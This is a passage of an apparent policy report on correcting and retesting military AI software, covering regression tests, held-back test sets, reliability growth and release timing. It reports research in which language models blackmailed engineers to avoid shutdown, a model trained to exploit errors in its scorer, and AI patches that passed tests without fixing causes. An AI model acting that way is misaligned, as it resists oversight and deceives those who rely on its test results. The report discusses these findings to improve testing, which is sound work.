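MIL-STD-882, the American military's system safety standard, ranks design changes first, then safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. The quickest remedies for the dusk error are among the weakest. The allies could restrict use today, add the check within the month and then retrain the model, lifting the restriction only when the new version has passed its tests. The check would still be worth keeping after that because it also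 protects friendly vehicles from errors that nobody has found yet.

Testers first run the retrained model on the pictures that exposed the fault. If it mislabels 4 of the original 200, its error rate on them has fallen from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. But if it mislabels 16 of 200 new pictures from another training area, 8 per cent is the better estimate, and the model has partly learned the first area's trees and roads.

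Regression tests come next, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it could already do. Engineers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. An overall score can hide this damage. Suppose the old version labels 1,900 of 2,000 stored images correctly and the new one labels 1,920. The new version may have corrected 60 old errors and made 40 new ones. If 30 of the 40 new errors are on images of ambulances in snow, nobody should release the new version. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions image by image and look at what the new errors have in common.

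Some drones still lack the fix after its release because they are in storage or at sea. Others run a version of the model that an ally has retrained on its own pictures. The supplier's new file would overwrite that work, so those allies have to repeat the retraining and the tests themselves. They may find the British test pictures more useful than the fix.

Allies should also measure how long each country stays exposed, not just how many have installed the fix. If four of five allies install it after one week and the fifth takes 20, 80 per cent will have finished after the first week, but the fifth will account for 20 of the 24 total weeks of exposure. Each military can confirm what it is running by sending the digital fingerprint of every model file in use to the office that tracks the fix.

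### How militaries already do this for equipment

American forces have long used a procedure called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. A 1985 military standard, now a handbook, describes it as a closed loop. Staff report every failure in testing, analysts find the cause, and a review board decides on a remedy and watches for patterns. The report stays open until somebody has shown that the remedy works. The proposed section 1501 would not require this last step. A loop like this might have forced somebody to deal with the Patriot's unreliable identification signal before the war.

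The US Air Force issues time compliance technical orders for urgent fixes to aircraft. An immediate-action order grounds an aircraft until mechanics carry it out, while less urgent orders set a deadline. Mechanics record compliance for each aircraft by serial number, so commanders can see which ones still need the fix. Foreign air forces that fly the F-16 can join a technical coordination group, through which the US Air Force gives them engineering support and technical orders.

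A fix can also restrict who uses a machine. The defence bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives released on 8 December would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7, the Air Force's new training jet, pending tests and corrective actions.

AI software could enforce an urgent fix more firmly than a mechanic's logbook can, by checking its own version against a list of recalled models at start-up and not starting if it found a match. But whoever controlled that list could switch off an ally's targeting software during a war. Poland has promised to keep Saturn's keys in Polish hands, so it would surely insist on running its own list, and would then have to decide on each recall itself.

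### A fix that satisfies only the test

Engineers can judge a retrained model only by testing it, and the model may do better on the test but still have the underlying fault. Retraining may also change the model's other behavior. By contrast, mechanics who replace a cracked bolt on an aircraft can see that the new bolt is sound, and the replacement does not usually change how the rest of the aircraft flies.

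*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers responded to earlier findings that some language models, placed in fictional dilemmas, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on responses that resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these examples cut its rate of misbehaviour on three tests of this kind from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

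The training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered situations outside those tests. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A different set of training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. It matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The result comes from one company's work on its own language models, and image recognition may behave differently. Kutasov and colleagues also think training directly on a problem is sensible when the problem is narrow.

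Engineers therefore need to know how narrow the dusk error is. If the software simply lacks pictures of bridge-layers in low light, adding them should fix it. But the software may label any unfamiliar vehicle as a launcher at dusk. Training it on bridge-layers would then correct only the mistake that people had noticed, and it might still mislabel a recovery vehicle or a mobile crane. Testers can tell these explanations apart by using dusk pictures of vehicles that the engineers left out of the training. Another team at Anthropic used a similar check when it deliberately trained a model to exploit 47 known errors in the system that scored the model's answers. The team held back five more errors to see whether the model had learned a general aim or only how to exploit those 47.

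Once engineers have used a test to choose a fix, the test score is no longer a fair measure of that fix, even if they never trained on the test. Suppose they produce 20 retrained versions, each of which would mislabel 10 per cent of all dusk pictures. They try every version on the same 100 pictures and choose the best. By luck alone, the winner will on average mislabel only about five, so the engineers report an error rate of 5 per cent. On 100 fresh pictures, the same version would mislabel about ten.

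The final test should therefore use cases that the developer has never seen, and another ally is well placed to collect and withhold them. Norway, for example, could photograph its own vehicles at dusk, run the retrained model on the pictures and tell the supplier only the score. Its roads and vehicles would differ from Britain's, and it would have no stake in the supplier's release date. Norway should also run the old version on the same pictures, because a poor score might be due to its cameras rather than the retraining.

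Norway would also have to limit the number of attempts. A supplier that submits 20 versions and learns all 20 scores is again choosing the version with the luckiest score, even though it has never seen a picture. The set becomes a less reliable test as the supplier learns more about it, so the allies would need to replace it from time to time and could take turns holding it.

### Measuring whether a system is improving

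Fixing one fault after another should make failures rarer. Engineers often track this with a reliability-growth model, which James Duane of General Electric proposed in the 1960s and the US Army statistician Larry Crow later put into statistical form:

N(t) = λt<sup>β</sup>

N(t) is the number of failures expected in the first t hours of use. λ sets the scale, and β shows the trend. The failure rate is steady if β is 1, falling if it is below 1, and rising if it is above 1.

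Suppose a system has failed 20 times by 1,000 hours and 30 times by 2,000. Dividing the second count by the first gives 30/20 = 2<sup>β</sup>, so β = ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.585. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, λβt<sup>β−1</sup>, which equals βN(t)/t. At 2,000 hours that is 0.585 × 30 / 2,000, or about 0.0088 failures an hour. The current mean time between failures is about 114 hours, compared with 50 hours over the first 1,000.

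The same curve predicts 45 failures by 4,000 hours. Such progress is slow, since the mean time between failures would not reach 200 hours until about hour 7,750. The figure of 114 hours is also rough, because chance could easily have produced 14 failures or six in the second 1,000 hours instead of 10. With 14 the figure would be about 77 hours, and with six it would be about 203.

The model assumes that engineers are gradually repairing one system while people use it in much the same way. A new screen or an extra check on friendly positions fits that assumption reasonably well, because the rest of the system stays as it was. Retraining doesn't fit because it can change the system's response to every picture at once, bringing back old faults and adding new ones. Once the AI model is retrained or replaced, the earlier hours are of little use in predicting the next failure, and the count should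 restart from zero. The count should also restart if the system moves from a training area to a war, or if investigators change what they count as a failure.

A military that updates its model every month may never have enough hours to draw a useful curve. It can still compare the failure rates of successive versions if each record includes the version. Allies running three different versions need a separate count for each.

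### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Better red-teaming can make the queue for repairs longer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to the company's most capable models to find software flaws. The company also keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and another 4,866 had been sent to the programs' maintainers.

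The count of 217 makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic (2026) has reported 5,087 flaws and counts 629 as patched, including some whose maintainers never replied. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and pointed out that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Even by Anthropic's figures, only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws have a patch, and Anthropic notes that a patch may not be widely installed.

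The trend gives some support to both sides. By 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the patched share had doubled from 6 per cent to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Human review is the bottleneck well before anyone writes a patch. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms that checked findings by hand confirmed 94 per cent of them. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports have to sort through them themselves. cURL's maintainers, who look after a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed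 25 of 34 published reports and rejected 19, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, but skilled people are still needed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models try to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause, and they sometimes changed how the program behaved. Developers have since released stronger models, and six hard cases are too few to show how well AI patches ordinary flaws.

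Flaws in military AI will often take longer to fix than these, because they may need new training data, trials with operators and approval from several countries. If allied red teams find ten flaws a month and the supplier can fix four, 72 will be waiting after a year, and a flaw found then will wait 18 months. A second red team would make the queue longer without making any drone safer. Allies planning a joint exercise should budget for people to confirm and fix the flaws found, starting with the most dangerous.

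### How fast to release new models

In a January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The department reasons that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

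Section 1512 of the text a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed in May has the same 30-day goal but is more cautious. It covers only centrally managed platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, and not software built for a single weapon or mission. It calls for adversarial testing and a registry of each system's versions and performance, and the department's existing testing rules would still apply. However, the yearly reports to Congress would describe progress towards the 30-day goal, not how often the new models failed.

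The best argument for speed is that waiting also does harm. An old model keeps making errors that a newer one would avoid, and enemies have had longer to study it. Fixes also arrive in updates, so a military that takes six months to approve an update waits six months for a fix. The Department of War wants feedback from operators within days and systems whose components can be replaced quickly. Both would help a military remove a faulty model as well as field a new one.

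Critics want more protection before release. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put robust guardrails in the annual defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The critics' strongest argument is that some errors, such as a mistaken artillery strike, cannot be corrected the way a bad office summary can. A common supplier could also spread the same hidden fault to every ally within a month, and the work on Claude shows that a model can score well on a test and still have such a fault. Under the Pentagon's strategy, funding will depend mainly on measures of use and mission impact, but heavy use does not show that a model is right.

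How long to test a new version before release depends on how many extra errors the delay causes and how many the test prevents. Suppose the old version causes ten serious errors a month and the new one five, but there is a one in ten chance that the new version has a hidden fault that will cause 100 more. Releasing it at once leads to an expected ten extra errors. A six-month test that catches every fault leads to 30, because the old version stays in use. A 30-day test that catches 80 per cent of such faults is the best of the three, with five extra errors from the delay and an expected two from missed faults.

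If the hidden fault would cause 2,000 errors instead, the 30-day test costs 45 and the six-month test is better. Short tests therefore suit software whose errors are small or quick to notice, and weapons usually need longer ones. Thirty days is enough for some retests but not others:

| Retest | Does it fit in 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Known failures and stored regression images | Yes. At ten images a second, 100,000 take under three hours |
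| Another ally's held-back cases | Yes, if that ally already has permission to receive the model |
| Known attacks on a language model | Yes, though inventing new attacks has no natural end |
| Operators working with planted errors | Yes, for a small group of crews |
| Links between two countries' secret networks | Only if a test connection already exists |
| Showing no more than one failure per 1,000 hours | Rarely. It takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or 25 drones flying four hours a day |
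| Snow, summer haze and autumn leaves | No, except with stored or simulated pictures |

A military could release a model in stages as these results arrive. Office staff might get it within 30 days, intelligence analysts after the tests with operators, and weapon crews after the field trials. The old version should stay available in case the new one proves worse. Section 1513 of the subcommittee's text would support this approach, since it calls for safeguards and notifications when a system has only conditional or temporary approval.

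Staged release is harder for an alliance whose members move at different speeds. If American forces took a new version every 30 days and Poland needed 90 days to test each one, Poland would always be about three versions behind. American failure reports would often concern a version Poland had not yet installed, and the supplier might have stopped fixing the version Poland was using. Allies' contracts could require suppliers to keep fixing each version for a set period, such as a year.
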